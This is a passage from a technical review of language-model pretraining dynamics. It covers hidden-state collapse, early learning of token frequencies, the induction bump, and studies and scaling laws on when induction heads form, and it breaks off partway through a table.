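The number is 10 when ten directions have equal shares and close to 1 when one direction dominates. It falls rapidly at the start of pretraining, while the learning rate is still rising, so hidden states become alike across different texts as well as within one text. During this period, the models give repetitive answers that ignore the context. The number then grows two- to threefold as the models learn common short sequences.

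Li and colleagues also observed that loss falls almost continuously throughout pretraining. This is the clearest difference from the moving-window sum task, where the collapsed network makes almost no progress. The collapse during pretraining also happens while the learning rate is changing, so it doesn't count as abrupt learning.

### Learning token frequencies first

A simpler explanation for repetitive output is that a language model first learns how common each token is. Until it can use the context, its best prediction is the same at every position. Suppose that the model always predicts the distribution $q$, and that token $v$ makes up a share $f_v$ of the text. The loss is then

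$$-\sum_v f_v\ln q_v=\underbrace{-\sum_v f_v\ln f_v}_{\text{frequency loss}}+\;D_{\mathrm{KL}}(f\,\Vert\,q)$$

The last term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far $q$ is from the true frequencies $f$ and is zero only when $q = f$. A model that ignores context therefore does best by predicting $f$, which gives the frequency loss. If it makes the same prediction everywhere, the parts of its hidden states that affect predictions must also be much the same.

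Frequencies alone can produce extreme repetition, because the usual ways of generating text favour the most likely token. If a model always picks that token, a tiny advantage in probability is enough to make it repeat. In the moving-window sum, 0 is the correct answer for 6.25% of the sums and each of the other numbers for 5.86%. A network that had learned only these frequencies would output 0 at every position after the first, although its predicted probabilities would be almost equal.

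Language models repeat the most common tokens at this stage. Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, trained five GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters and different seeds. At step 100, "the", the comma and the full stop made up 99.8% of the tokens they generated. By step 1,000, the models were repeating short phrases, and 86.5% of their completions contained "of the first". Chang and colleagues sampled with a temperature of 0.3, which exaggerates differences in probability. At that temperature, a token with ten times the probability of another appears over 2,000 times as often, so the models' actual predictions were less repetitive than the generated text.

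The models' predicted probabilities also follow token frequencies, so the pattern does not depend on how researchers generate text. In the GPT-2 runs, these probabilities came closest to the frequencies of single tokens around step 1,000, then to those of pairs, triples and longer sequences in turn. An earlier study, *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021), found that the predictions of four language models first moved towards overall token frequencies and later away from them. The effect was particularly strong in LSTMs, an older type of network that processes text one token at a time.

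Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, extended this to more than 1,400 checkpoints. They tried to predict the probability a model gives to a word from the word's frequency, the frequency of the five-word sequence it completes, and its similarity in meaning to the preceding words. They divide training into three phases:

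- In the first phase, the influence of word frequency rises sharply from near zero, while that of five-word sequences does not increase.
- The influence of word frequency then declines, and that of five-word sequences grows.
- Later changes are slower, and the balance between the influences begins to settle.

At the peak of the first phase, the three quantities together explained between 86% and 98% of the variation in the models' predictions. The same phases occurred in Pythia, GPT-2 models, and two non-transformer architectures, Mamba and RWKV. When Michaelov and colleagues trained Pythia, Mamba and RWKV models on the same text in the same order, the predictions of all three correlated at 0.93 or more at every checkpoint from step 80 onwards. Because the first phase also occurs in models without transformer attention, it can't require a slow search for the right transformer attention pattern.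 The comparison covers only predictions, so it doesn't show whether the hidden states of Mamba and RWKV also become parallel.

The frequency explanation also accounts for the different loss curves. In ordinary text, a few tokens are very common and most are rare, so learning the frequencies lowers the loss substantially. In the moving-window sum, the 17 possible answers are almost equally common, so knowing their exact frequencies lowers the loss by only about 0.0001 nats compared with a uniform guess. A network that makes the same prediction everywhere is therefore on a plateau in the synthetic task, while a language model in a similar state can still be improving quickly.

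The attention and frequency-learning explanations are compatible, since a network may predict overall frequencies because it hasn't yet learned to attend to more useful information. They differ more in how they explain the end of this early state. In the moving-window sum, the network can hardly improve its predictions of the later outputs without attending to earlier positions. A language model, however, can improve by using only the current token, for instance by learning that "the" often follows "of". The two-layer model that Hoogland and colleagues studied learned such pairs in its first stage. The fall in hidden-state similarity in OLMo-2 from step 150 to step 600 could therefore come from learning token pairs while attention is still close to uniform.

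Some evidence for a general tendency to copy is ambiguous in the same way. *Mitigating the Learning Bias towards Repetition by Self-Contrastive Training for Open-Ended Generation* (2023) reports that, early on, a GPT-2 model trained from scratch predicted a token already in the preceding text at about 90% of positions. The paper interprets this as a preference for copying, but a model that predicted only common tokens would produce a similar result, because commas and words such as "the" occur in almost any passage. The model also trained on the same 1,000 sequences 100 times, which is unlike ordinary pretraining.

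A more direct test would give a model the token frequencies before training starts. Output layers often include a bias, a number added to each token's score regardless of context. *A Natural Bias for Language Generation Models* (2022) describes translation models with biases initialised to the logarithms of the token frequencies. These models reached higher translation scores earlier in training than models with standard initial values, though their final scores were not always higher. The paper suggests that the bias can then represent the frequencies while the rest of the network specialises in other things. Repeating this experiment with a language model and measuring the cosine similarity between hidden states would help distinguish the explanations. If hidden states became parallel mainly because they had to represent frequencies, the collapse should be much weaker with this initialisation.

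In Pythia, hidden states become nearly parallel within a few steps, but in most of the models that Michaelov and colleagues studied, their three quantities explained less than half of the variation in predictions up to about step 32. So the states may become parallel before the model has learned the token frequencies well. The frequency explanation could still be right, because the first updates could push every position towards the same common tokens long before the probabilities are accurate. But a close match to token frequencies and a high cosine similarity are separate events, and researchers would have to measure both at the same checkpoints to establish their order.

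### When collapse is a training failure

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Post-Norm Transformers Collapse*, prove a connection between parallel hidden states and the frequency loss. Let $\mathbf X$ contain the final hidden states at $n$ positions, let $\varepsilon$ be their total distance from their average (the square root of the summed squared distances), and let $\mathbf W$ be the output matrix. The loss then satisfies

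$$L\;\ge\;L_{\text{freq}}-\frac{2}{\sqrt n}\,\lVert\mathbf W\rVert\,\varepsilon$$

where $L_{\text{freq}}$ is the frequency loss for the sequence and $\lVert\mathbf W\rVert$ is the largest factor by which the output matrix can stretch a vector. If all hidden states are identical, $\varepsilon$ is zero and the model can do no better than the frequency loss. If its predictions also match the frequencies exactly, the gradients in the collapsed layers vanish.

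The result is much weaker for states that are only roughly parallel. For eight states of equal length $r$ with pairwise cosine similarities of 0.9, the subtracted term is about $0.6\,\lVert\mathbf W\rVert r$. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and scores of typical size 1, this term exceeds 100 nats, ten times the loss of a model that gives every token equal probability. At a similarity of 0.9, the theorem therefore sets no useful limit on Pythia's loss. Small differences between nearly parallel states can still carry a lot of information about the next token.

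Wang and colleagues studied 48-layer Post-Norm networks, which rescale the hidden state after adding each layer's contribution. Most deep language models now use some form of Pre-Norm, which rescales only the input to each layer. One Post-Norm run trained normally until around step 2,644, when hidden-state similarity and loss both rose sharply. In collapsed runs, the loss stayed near the frequency loss. At a slightly lower learning rate, the same network trained for 40,000 steps without collapsing.

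This differs from the early repetition in Pythia and OLMo-2. The Post-Norm network loses abilities it already had and does not recover, whereas OLMo-2 leaves its repetitive state within a few hundred steps. The cause of the failure to recover is also specific to the Post-Norm design. Once the hidden states are nearly identical, they grow longer, and the rescaling step then shrinks the gradients passed back to earlier layers. In the Pre-Norm design, part of the gradient bypasses the rescaling. The small network trained on the moving-window sum uses the Pre-Norm design and escapes its plateau.

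One part of the analysis may still apply to ordinary pretraining. With near-uniform attention, a head at position $i$ averages over the first $i$ tokens, and at position 100 one more token changes this average by about 1%. Neighbouring positions therefore receive almost the same information. Wang and colleagues show that this averaging makes hidden states more alike with each layer before training begins, and that removing it from the attention weights suppresses most of the increase. The effect also exists in Pre-Norm networks, but it weakens in deeper layers. It may be one reason Pythia's similarity starts at 0.4 or higher, whereas the similarity of unrelated random vectors would be close to 0. It doesn't explain the further rise above 0.9 during training.

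### A change in Pythia's hidden states between steps 256 and 512

Evidence on how Pythia leaves the early state comes from Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*. They gave 19 checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B the same 96 books, scientific papers and government reports, using the first 2,048 tokens of each. For every document and layer, they measured how far the average hidden state was from that of the other documents, relative to the variation within the document. They also measured the number of directions over which the hidden states within a document varied:

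$$d_C=\frac{(\operatorname{tr}C)^2}{\operatorname{tr}C^2}$$

Here $C$ is the covariance matrix of the document's hidden states, and $\operatorname{tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If the variation is spread equally over $k$ directions, $d_C=k$.

The two measures place each document at a point on a plane. Song and colleagues marked the region where the deeper-layer hidden states of eight other, fully trained models lie. Almost none of Pythia's deep-layer points lay in this region at step 256, but the vast majority did by step 512. Over the same interval, the tendency for a change in hidden states at one layer to continue in the next nearly disappeared.

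The number of directions $d_C$ fell sharply early in training and then recovered, which fits the collapse that Li and colleagues found. This pattern also adds to Gopalani and Hu's result. Hidden states can have a high cosine similarity simply because they share a large component, such as one that represents token frequencies. Song and colleagues remove this shared component by subtracting each document's average before they calculate $d_C$. The early fall in $d_C$ therefore suggests that the remaining differences between positions also become simpler for a time.

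Song and colleagues interpret the change as a phase transition, a term from physics for an abrupt change such as freezing. But Pythia has no checkpoint between steps 256 and 512, so the change could have taken two hundred steps or just a few. A third measure, which tracks whether nearby documents move closer together from one layer to the next, changed without a jump. Position on the plane can also be misleading, because 89% of the deep-layer points already lay in the trained region before training, although the hidden states were still drifting through it from layer to layer.

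Song and colleagues compare the change to the formation of induction heads, whose timing in Pythia other researchers have estimated separately. They call the two consistent, but this is an interpretation, because they measured hidden states and not what individual heads attend to. Testing the connection would require prefix-matching scores from the same run, preferably with new checkpoints between steps 256 and 512. If the hidden states changed clearly before any head began to match prefixes, the formation of induction heads could not have caused the change.

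## The induction bump

Induction heads form during a short stretch of pretraining in which the model's loss falls more steeply than just before or just after. This bend in the loss curve is called the induction bump. In the language models that Olsson and colleagues trained, it was the only place where the curve did not steadily flatten. Induction heads also form in small transformers trained on synthetic tasks, where the loss plateaus and then drops, so the bump is the easiest sudden change in pretraining to compare with a synthetic one.

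### The evidence from 34 language models

Olsson and colleagues trained 34 models once each. Twelve were small, with one to six layers, and half of these had only attention layers. Six were larger, with 13 million to 13 billion parameters. The rest were either versions of the small models trained on a dataset of books or models with a modified form of attention. Each small model was trained on about 10 billion tokens, with a checkpoint saved every 50 steps.

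To measure in-context learning, they compared the loss at two positions in a text:

$$S=L_{50}-L_{500}$$

Here $L_{50}$ and $L_{500}$ are the average losses on the 50th and 500th tokens. A model that doesn't use the text between these positions scores about zero. The score was below 0.15 nats early in training and rose to about 0.4 nats between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. At 0.4 nats, the model typically assigns the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. More than three quarters of the final score developed in this window, which falls within roughly the first 1–2% of a large model's training. Afterwards the score stayed roughly constant.

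The prefix-matching scores of some heads rose abruptly in the same window. Predictions of individual tokens also changed in the way induction heads would cause. Olsson and colleagues compared predictions before and after the bump on the opening of a Harry Potter novel. The models became better at completing "The Dursleys", which occurs several times in the passage. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. This mistake is evidence of induction heads because a general improvement at English would not explain it.

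In the small models, the bump came between about 1 and 3 billion tokens, and the learning rate warmup lasted for the first 1.5 billion. Because the two overlap, the bump in these models does not strictly meet the definition of abrupt learning. But the warmup can't be the whole cause, because one-layer models had no bump.

### Letting one layer form the circuit

One-layer models also formed no induction heads, and their in-context learning score stayed low. This is expected if the bump depends on the circuit, which normally needs two layers. But one-layer models differ from deeper ones in many other ways, so Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture to let a single layer form the circuit.

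In their "smeared key" models, each head mixes the key at position $j$ with the key at the position before it:

$$k_j'=\sigma(\alpha)\,k_j+\big(1-\sigma(\alpha)\big)\,k_{j-1}$$

The head learns the number $\alpha$, and the function $\sigma$ turns it into a proportion between 0 and 1. The key at "Keller" then contains some information about "Anna", so no earlier head has to supply it. With this change, one-layer models showed the sudden improvement in in-context learning, and in two-layer models it came earlier than in ordinary models with the same training.

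This is one of the few experiments to alter a suspected cause of a sudden change in language-model training and observe the effect. The result supports the idea that in ordinary models, the change can't happen until two heads in different layers work together. However, the one-layer smeared-key model still changed abruptly, so the dependence between layers can't be the only cause. Even in one layer, a head has to match the right token and copy it to the output, and neither operation helps much without the other.

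### Removing heads from trained models

Olsson and colleagues also removed heads one at a time from the small models at many checkpoints, making more than 50,000 removals in total. Each time, they deleted what the head adds to the hidden state but kept the attention patterns of later heads fixed, which separates the head's own contribution from its effect on where later heads attend. In small attention-only models, induction heads accounted for almost all of the in-context learning from the start of the bump until the end of training.

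The evidence becomes weaker as the models become larger and more like those in practical use:

| | Small, attention only | Small, with feed-forward layers | 13 million to 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints per run | 200 | 200 | 14 or 15 |
| Induction heads and score rise together | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Removal of single heads | Removes almost all in-context learning | Reduces it, but harder to interpret | Not attempted |
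| Olsson and colleagues' rating of the claim that induction heads produce most in-context learning | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

Feed-forward layers make the results harder to interpret because they respond to combinations of the outputs of several heads. Removing a head may disturb such a layer even if the head plays no real part in in-context learning. In the six-layer model with feed-forward layers, removing one of the induction heads changed the score in the opposite direction, and Olsson and colleagues could not explain why.

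The timing is uncertain in the larger models because the researchers saved them at step numbers that double each time. For the models up to 810 million parameters, this works out to checkpoints at about 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens, so only one lies between 2.5 and 5 billion. Two changes a billion tokens apart could look simultaneous.

For the smallest models, a separate check confirmed that the circuit works roughly as described. In a comment published with the paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported replacing the attention patterns of heads in two-layer models with idealised ones. Perfect attention to the previous token recovered 99% of the increase in loss caused by removing the previous-token head. For the induction head, a simple rule of attending to the first token of the text and to exact matches recovered about 65%. Adding matches of two preceding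 tokens recovered another 10%, so real induction heads do somewhat more than the textbook rule.

### Learning Markov chains in context

Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, reproduced the formation of the circuit on a task with a known best solution. Each training sequence comes from a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the current one. Every sequence has its own transition probabilities, so the model has to estimate them from the sequence itself. If the chain has $k$ states, the current state is $i$, and $i$ has been followed by another state $N_i$ times before, $c_{ij}$ of them by state $j$, the estimated probability that $j$ comes next is

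$$\frac{c_{ij}+1}{N_i+k}$$

Suppose a two-state chain has produced the sequence a b a b b a. Both earlier occurrences of "a" preceded a "b", so the formula gives "b" a probability of $3/4$ of coming next. A model that counted only how often each state occurs would give it $1/2$, because the sequence contains three of each.

A two-layer attention-only transformer passed through three stages. It first gave all states equal probability, then quickly learned to use the frequencies of single states in the sequence. Its loss then improved only slightly for a long period before a second rapid drop brought it close to the best possible value. Its attention was uniform at first, but by the end the first layer attended to the previous state, and the second layer attended to the states that had followed earlier occurrences of the current one. This is an induction head that averages over all earlier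 matches. A one-layer transformer did not make the second drop, just as one-layer language models have no bump.

When Edelman and colleagues changed the training data so that the frequencies of single states carried no information, the transformers learned much faster and had no long plateau, even on test sequences from the original task. The long plateau therefore occurs both because the circuit is difficult to form and because the partial solution delays it.

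Their analysis of a simplified model suggests how this happens. At the start, the gradient pushes the second layer towards matching identical states, but it gives the first layer no useful information about the previous position and mostly strengthens attention to the current one. If the second layer changes slowly, the model moves towards counting single states. The first layer starts attending to the previous position only once the second layer has begun to match identical states. In practice, the simplified model spent little or no time on this partial solution, so the explanation is less certain for the full transformer.

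### Intervening during training

Reddy (2023) also found that induction heads form suddenly, in a three-layer network that learned an in-context task. To explain the change, he tracked quantities inside the network that change along with the loss, which can show correlation but not cause. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) instead intervened on the network with a method they call clamping, which fixes selected internal values throughout training while the rest of the network learns.

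In one synthetic task, a two-layer network is given two images from different classes, each followed by a label, and must then label a third image from one of those two classes. The labels change at random between sequences, so memorising which label belongs to which image doesn't help. The network soon learns to choose between the two labels in the sequence, which raises accuracy from 20% to 50%. The loss then plateaus at $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, before dropping to nearly zero as induction heads form.

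The network's training sequences are drawn from 78,400 possible ones, so some repeat. But after the loss dropped, the network also handled new images and new pairs of labels, so it had learned a general rule.

Singh and colleagues used clamping to identify three parts of the circuit, each of which develops smoothly. They suggest that these parts interact to produce the apparently discontinuous drop. One part copies the label from the input to the output. Earlier research had concentrated on how the circuit finds the right token and had often assumed that copying was easy. In the saddle account, a third part matters because each additional small factor lengthens the wait before the drop.

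Their experiments also show that removing one head at a time can make useful heads look unimportant. All eight heads in the second layer behaved to some extent like induction heads. Removing the strongest lowered accuracy by only about 1 percentage point, and removing any other had almost no effect. Yet the model reached about 98% accuracy with only the strongest head, and about the same with only the other seven. If a language model has duplicate induction heads, researchers who remove them one at a time would underestimate their contribution.

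The spare heads also made the loss drop sooner. The network still learned the task with any single second-layer head active throughout training, but the drop came later.

### A loss with two attention strengths

In April 2026, Gibson, Cui and Reddy, in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, reduced the Markov-chain task to two numbers that account for most of the change. They first used the symmetry between states to simplify a two-layer transformer. When they trained the simplified model, most of its remaining parameters stayed at zero. The plateau and the drop depended mainly on $\delta$, the strength with which the first layer prefers the previous position, and $\beta$, the strength with which the second layer looks for matches. Before the softmax, the attention scores from position $i$ to position $j$ are

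$$a^{(1)}_{ij}=\begin{cases}\delta & j=i-1\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad\qquad a^{(2)}_{ij}=\beta\,m_{ij}$$

where $m_{ij}$ is the share of the first layer's attention at position $j$ that falls on copies of the state at position $i$. If $\delta$ is large, $m_{ij}$ is close to 1 when the state before $j$ matches the current one, and close to 0 otherwise. If $\beta$ is large too, the second layer attends only to states that followed such a match, which is what an induction head does.

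At $\delta=\beta=0$, both layers attend uniformly and the model can only count single states. Near this point, the loss is approximately

$$L\approx L_0-c_\beta\,\beta-c_\delta\,\delta-c\,\beta\delta$$

where $L_0$ is the loss on the plateau. With only the last term, the origin would be a saddle like the one in the two-weight model. The two strengths could then lower the loss by both becoming positive or both becoming negative.

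Gibson and colleagues show that the first two slopes, $c_\beta$ and $c_\delta$, are small but positive, so the loss landscape tilts towards the induction head. $c_\delta$ is positive because a random chain is slightly more likely than chance to return to the state it was in before the current one. With ten equally common states, their formula gives a return probability of about 10.8% instead of 10%. A little attention to the previous position therefore helps even before the second layer does any matching.

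The slope for $\beta$ arises because the first layer averages over all earlier positions, including the one immediately before. When a state follows "a", that average contains slightly more "a" than usual. The second layer can use this small excess to find the right positions before the first layer has learned to attend specifically to the previous position.

Both slopes are very small in long sequences, so the plateau looks flat. Once the two strengths are of order one, the loss drops sharply because the softmax exponentiates its scores. If the first layer can attend to 100 positions, for example, a steady rise in $\delta$ abruptly shifts its attention to the previous position, which gets 1% at $\delta=0$ and 3% at $\delta=1$, but 17% at $\delta=3$, 60% at $\delta=5$ and 92% at $\delta=7$.

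To test the theory, Gibson and colleagues replaced the second-to-last state in each sequence with a random one. This removes the advantage of attending to the previous position but leaves the longer patterns intact. As predicted, $\beta$ still grew in proportion to training time. $\delta$ grew quadratically instead of linearly, because its rate of growth now depended only on $\beta$.

In this explanation, unlike the pure saddle account, the loss has a slight slope at the origin, so the network does not need a small push from its initial weights to leave the plateau. The wait depends mainly on how steep the slope is. The slopes come from statistics of the data and become gentler as sequences grow longer. The predicted delay held in both the simplified model and a more standard transformer when both were trained with stochastic gradient descent and one particular position encoding. Gibson and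 colleagues say that more sophisticated optimisers and position encodings add effects that the theory does not capture, so timing under Adam, the usual kind of optimiser in pretraining, may not follow the same formula.

### The bump and the four tests

The induction circuit meets the criterion of a shared signature, because the same two-layer circuit forms abruptly in language models and on the Markov-chain task, and ordinary one-layer transformers don't acquire it in either case. However, the prefix-matching score can't be used to tell whether attention was near uniform beforehand, because a head that always attends to the previous token also scores near zero, even though its attention is as sharp as possible.

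The loss on synthetic tasks is nearly flat before it drops, while a language model's loss is already falling when the induction bump interrupts it. This is partly because a language model's total loss averages over many skills. The in-context learning score isolates the effect better and looks more like the synthetic loss, staying low and then changing rapidly. But the score measures the difference in loss between token positions, so it can stay low even while predictions improve at every position.

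The parts of the circuit may also depend on each other less in natural text. Many words can follow "well", but the word after "as well" is very often "as". A head that attends to the previous token lets a model use such sequences without an induction head, so developing one early reduces the loss. The two-layer language model that Hoogland and colleagues studied did form previous-token heads before induction heads. In Edelman and colleagues' simplified model, by contrast, the second layer moves towards its solution first. Synthetic tasks may therefore explain the delay in learning to match and copy better than the delay in forming the previous-token head.

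The smeared-key models provide the experimental test, at least for one and two layers. In these models, making one part of the circuit easier to form makes the bump appear earlier. They do not reproduce the other main synthetic finding, that a partial solution delays the circuit. Testing that finding in pretraining would require natural text in which word frequencies within a passage don't help prediction but repeated pairs do, and such text is hard to construct without changing much else. Edelman and colleagues leave open how far their findings extend to language.

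The evidence on timing is mixed. The two-strength theory predicts that the circuit forms later in longer sequences, which researchers can check in language models. But no theory based on synthetic tasks predicts the token counts that Olsson and colleagues report. The bump came at a broadly similar point in models from 13 million to 13 billion parameters, so researchers could have used those runs to guess roughly when it would appear in another model with similar training, without knowing its cause.

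### How much in-context learning induction heads explain

Many researchers use "in-context learning" to mean few-shot learning, in which a model does a task on a new input after seeing several examples of the task in its prompt. Olsson and colleagues chose the difference in loss between positions as their measure because it is more general, and they acknowledge that it doesn't isolate particular abilities.

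The in-context learning score is nearly the same for a two-layer model and one with 13 billion parameters. The larger model predicts better at every position, but it gains most of its advantage within the first ten tokens, which the score does not measure. So even if induction heads produced the entire score, that would not show that they are responsible for what large models can do with a few examples.

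Olsson and colleagues looked in their largest model for examples of induction heads doing more than copying. One head, which scored 0.85 on prefix matching, also attended to the next word to be translated when the same sentence appeared in English, French and German. Another, which scored 0.94, helped to sort made-up lines into categories, such as a month followed by an animal or a colour followed by a fruit. It put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right category. These examples make it plausible that induction heads have a broad role, but a few selected heads can't establish how much of a model's in-context learning comes from induction heads.

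A different candidate is a task vector, an internal summary of which task the context contains. Gibson and colleagues found such a mechanism when they trained transformers on a limited number of Markov chains. The second layer averaged information from the whole sequence to identify the chain, rather than searching for matches, and a feed-forward layer used the result to retrieve the transition probabilities. When they inserted the summary of one sequence into the network's processing of another, the network predicted according to the first sequence's chain.

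The number of chains in training determined which mechanism the network used. With fewer than about 94 chains, the network usually memorised them and never formed an induction head. With more, an induction head formed first, but for up to an estimated 7,000 chains, the memorising circuit would replace it if training continued for long enough. Either mechanism can therefore produce a low loss on later tokens, and the network may use a different one at the end of training than it did just after a sudden drop.

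Olsson and colleagues allow that new mechanisms could also develop in language models after the bump while the score stays constant, so they consider the evidence stronger for the time of the bump than for the end of training. Gibson and colleagues describe both induction heads and task representations as plausible in large language models, but note that nobody has yet found a circuit in those models that produces task representations.

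The comparison with synthetic plateaus could hold even if induction heads account for only a small part of a large model's in-context learning, because the circuit could still form suddenly for the reasons that the synthetic tasks suggest. The dispute over how much induction heads contribute matters more for the bump in the total loss. If other circuits that combine layers form at the same time, as Olsson and colleagues suspect may happen in larger models, the bump includes changes that a task built around induction can't reproduce. This seems less likely in the smallest models, because the smeared-key design produced the same sudden improvement in a one-layer model, which has no layers to combine.

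## What sets the time at which induction heads form

On synthetic tasks, induction heads form later when the training sequences are longer, but in language models trained on ordinary text, longer sequences usually make them form after fewer steps. Repetition shortens the plateau on synthetic tasks, whereas in ordinary text it mainly changes how fast the heads strengthen once they have begun to form. An explanation of the induction bump based on synthetic tasks has to account for both differences.

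### The wait on a task with one relevant token

Zucchet and colleagues began with a task in which the correct output depends on only one token. The network receives $T$ tokens, each a random vector of $d$ numbers, and has to output a fixed linear function of the last one, $y^*=W^*x_T$. It therefore has to learn both to attend to the last token and to apply the matrix $W^*$.

Their simplified model has one trainable attention score for each position and a trainable matrix $W$. Two numbers are enough to describe its training. The first, $w$, measures how far $W$ has grown in the direction of $W^*$, and the second, $\Delta a$, is the gap between the score of the last position and the score of the others. Both start at zero. Under gradient flow, they at first change at approximately these rates:

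$$\dot w=r\,(1+\Delta a),\qquad \dot{\Delta a}=r\,w,\qquad r=\frac{1}{\sqrt d\,T}$$

Attention is uniform at the start, so the last vector, which is the relevant one, gets only $1/T$ of the weight and $W$ learns slowly. The attention scores don't change while $W$ is zero, because the output is then zero wherever the model attends. Once $W$ has grown a little, attending more to the last vector lowers the loss, and this extra attention makes $W$ grow faster. $W$ and the attention reinforce each other as the two weights do near a saddle, but $W$ also receives a small constant push, so the model can leave the plateau even if $W$ and the attention scores start at exactly zero.

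Since $r$ multiplies every rate, the plateau's duration is proportional to $1/r=\sqrt d\,T$, apart from a logarithmic factor in the approximate formula. Doubling the sequence length should therefore double the duration, and doubling the dimension should multiply it by about 1.4. Simulations of the simplified model gave exponents of 0.99 for sequence length and 0.49 for dimension, almost exactly the predicted 1 and 0.5.

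The exponents change in real transformers, although longer sequences and higher dimensions still delay learning:

| Model and task | Exponent of sequence length | Exponent of dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified model, one relevant token | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| Two-layer transformer, Adam | 0.80 | 1.29 |
| One-layer transformer, Adam | 0.57 | 1.31 |
| One-layer transformer, stochastic gradient descent | 1.07 | 1.44 |

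In the transformer experiments, the relevant token could be anywhere in the sequence, and an extra number marked it. When Zucchet and colleagues kept the token at one position throughout training, the exponent of sequence length fell from 0.58 to 0.29. On the hardest versions of the task, Adam was up to almost a hundred times faster than stochastic gradient descent. The direction of the effect is therefore much more reliable than its size, which depends on the optimiser and details of the task.

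### Two kinds of repetition

Zucchet and colleagues then made the relevant vector appear $k$ times in each sequence. This gives it $k$ times as much weight under the initial uniform attention, and the length of the plateau becomes proportional to $\sqrt d\,T/k$. The task takes about as long to learn with four copies in a sequence of 1,024 vectors as with one copy in a sequence of 256.

They also tested repetition across the training data. With probability $p$, they replaced the relevant vector with one particular vector that stayed the same throughout training. The predicted plateau is then proportional to

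$$\frac{\sqrt d\,T}{\sqrt{p^2d+(1-p)^2}}$$

With $d=64$, this is $8T$ without repetition, $6.6T$ for $p=0.1$ and about $2T$ for $p=0.5$. The model quickly learns what to do with the frequent vector. Training then favors attention to the right position, which helps the model learn everything else. The plateau was shorter even when measured on data without the repeated vector. But the advantage is temporary, because the model later learns the rarer directions more slowly.

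### Associative recall

Induction heads come into play in the second task, associative recall. Each sequence lists pairs of tokens and ends with a query, such as K R, T M, S P and then T, for which the right answer is M. A four-layer transformer trained with Adam showed a single sharp improvement, and the attention patterns in both layers of the induction circuit became sparse at the same time. The number of steps until it reached 5% accuracy followed

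$$0.55\;N_{\text{tokens}}^{\,0.79}\;N_{\text{pairs}}^{\,2.25}$$

where $N_{\text{tokens}}$ is the size of the vocabulary and $N_{\text{pairs}}$ is the number of pairs in the sequence. Doubling the number of pairs makes the wait 4.8 times as long. Zucchet and colleagues suspect that the exponent is so high because two attention layers have to become sparse together, each adding to it. Part of it may also come from their choice of learning rates. They tuned the rate for each setting, and the harder settings needed smaller ones, which by itself increases the number of steps.

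Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, derived a similar dependence for a simplified two-layer transformer. The induction head in their model is made up of three numbers, one each for attending to the preceding item, matching the query, and copying the answer to the output. If all three start at zero and no others can change, the time until the head forms grows with the square of $N$, the number of pairs.

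The copying strength grows first, in a time proportional to $N$, because even an average over the whole context contains a little of the right answer. The matching strength grows next and, as in the two-strength theory of Gibson and colleagues, depends at first on the trace of the preceding item that an untrained first layer already carries. This trace is only about $1/N$ as strong as it will be later, and uniform attention in the second layer weakens the gradient by another factor of about $N$, so the matching strength needs a time proportional to $N^2$. Once it has grown, attention to the preceding item develops quickly.

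A formula for when a change happens doesn't determine how abrupt it is. Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Phase Transitions in Attention* about proofs that give only the order of magnitude of the time. They studied a one-layer network that has to output the previous token at each position, as the first layer of an induction circuit does. As they enlarged the training set, the loss with softmax attention dropped discontinuously at about 300 sequences. With linear attention, the network first learned to attend to all positions equally and then moved gradually towards the right one. The timing of both kinds of change could depend on sequence length in the same way.

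Repetition also helped models learn associative recall. They learned up to four times faster when the query and its answer appeared several times in each training sequence, and up to twice as fast when some queries were more common across the training data. Both speedups were measured on sequences without repetition. But too much repetition taught the models to choose the most frequent value in the sequence, a shortcut that often works when the query appears more than once but fails on the test data.

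### A law for ordinary text

Aoyama and colleagues looked for a similar formula in language models. They trained two-layer GPT-2 models with 50 million parameters on a billion tokens of English web text. In one set of runs, they varied the batch size from 4 to 512 sequences with a context length of 1,024 tokens, and in another they varied the context length from 4 to 2,048 tokens with a batch size of 16. They also trained versions with 125 million and 350 million parameters, and included six Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters.

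No induction heads formed with contexts of 4, 8 or 16 tokens. For the other 35 models, the number of steps $U$ until the prefix-matching score began to rise was approximately

$$U=\frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

where $B$ is the number of sequences per batch and $C$ is the context length. Each step processes $BC$ tokens, so the number of tokens seen by that point is

$$UBC=e^{13.26}\,B^{0.63}\,C^{0.38}$$

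Under the law, longer contexts make induction heads form after fewer steps but more tokens. For $B=16$ and $C=1024$, the law gives about 2,800 steps, or 46 million tokens. Doubling the context length reduces the steps by a factor of 1.54, to about 1,800, but raises the tokens by a factor of 1.30, to 60 million.

Model size had no significant effect on when induction heads formed. Olsson and colleagues likewise found that the bump in the loss curve came at a similar point in training for models of very different sizes. The law may also explain why earlier estimates differ, since the runs behind them used different batch sizes. Olsson and colleagues placed the change in their small models at 1 to 3 billion tokens, while *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (Aoyama and Wilcox, 2025) found induction heads forming anywhere from 64 million to 2 billion tokens.

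The predicted and observed numbers of tokens have a correlation of 0.986 across settings that range from about 500 to 2 million tokens per step, but this overstates the law's precision. Both numbers contain the factor $BC$, which varies several thousandfold, so they would correlate strongly even if the law predicted the number of steps poorly. A stricter test is to fit the law to four fifths of the models and predict the number of steps for the rest. In five such tests, the law explained between 77% and 93% of the variation on a logarithmic scale.

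Repeated runs show where it goes wrong. Aoyama and colleagues trained six of the settings with three seeds each, and the seeds agreed closely. They published the average dates as logarithms, which give these values if the base is 10:

| Batch size and context length | Steps according to the law | Steps measured |
|---|---|---|
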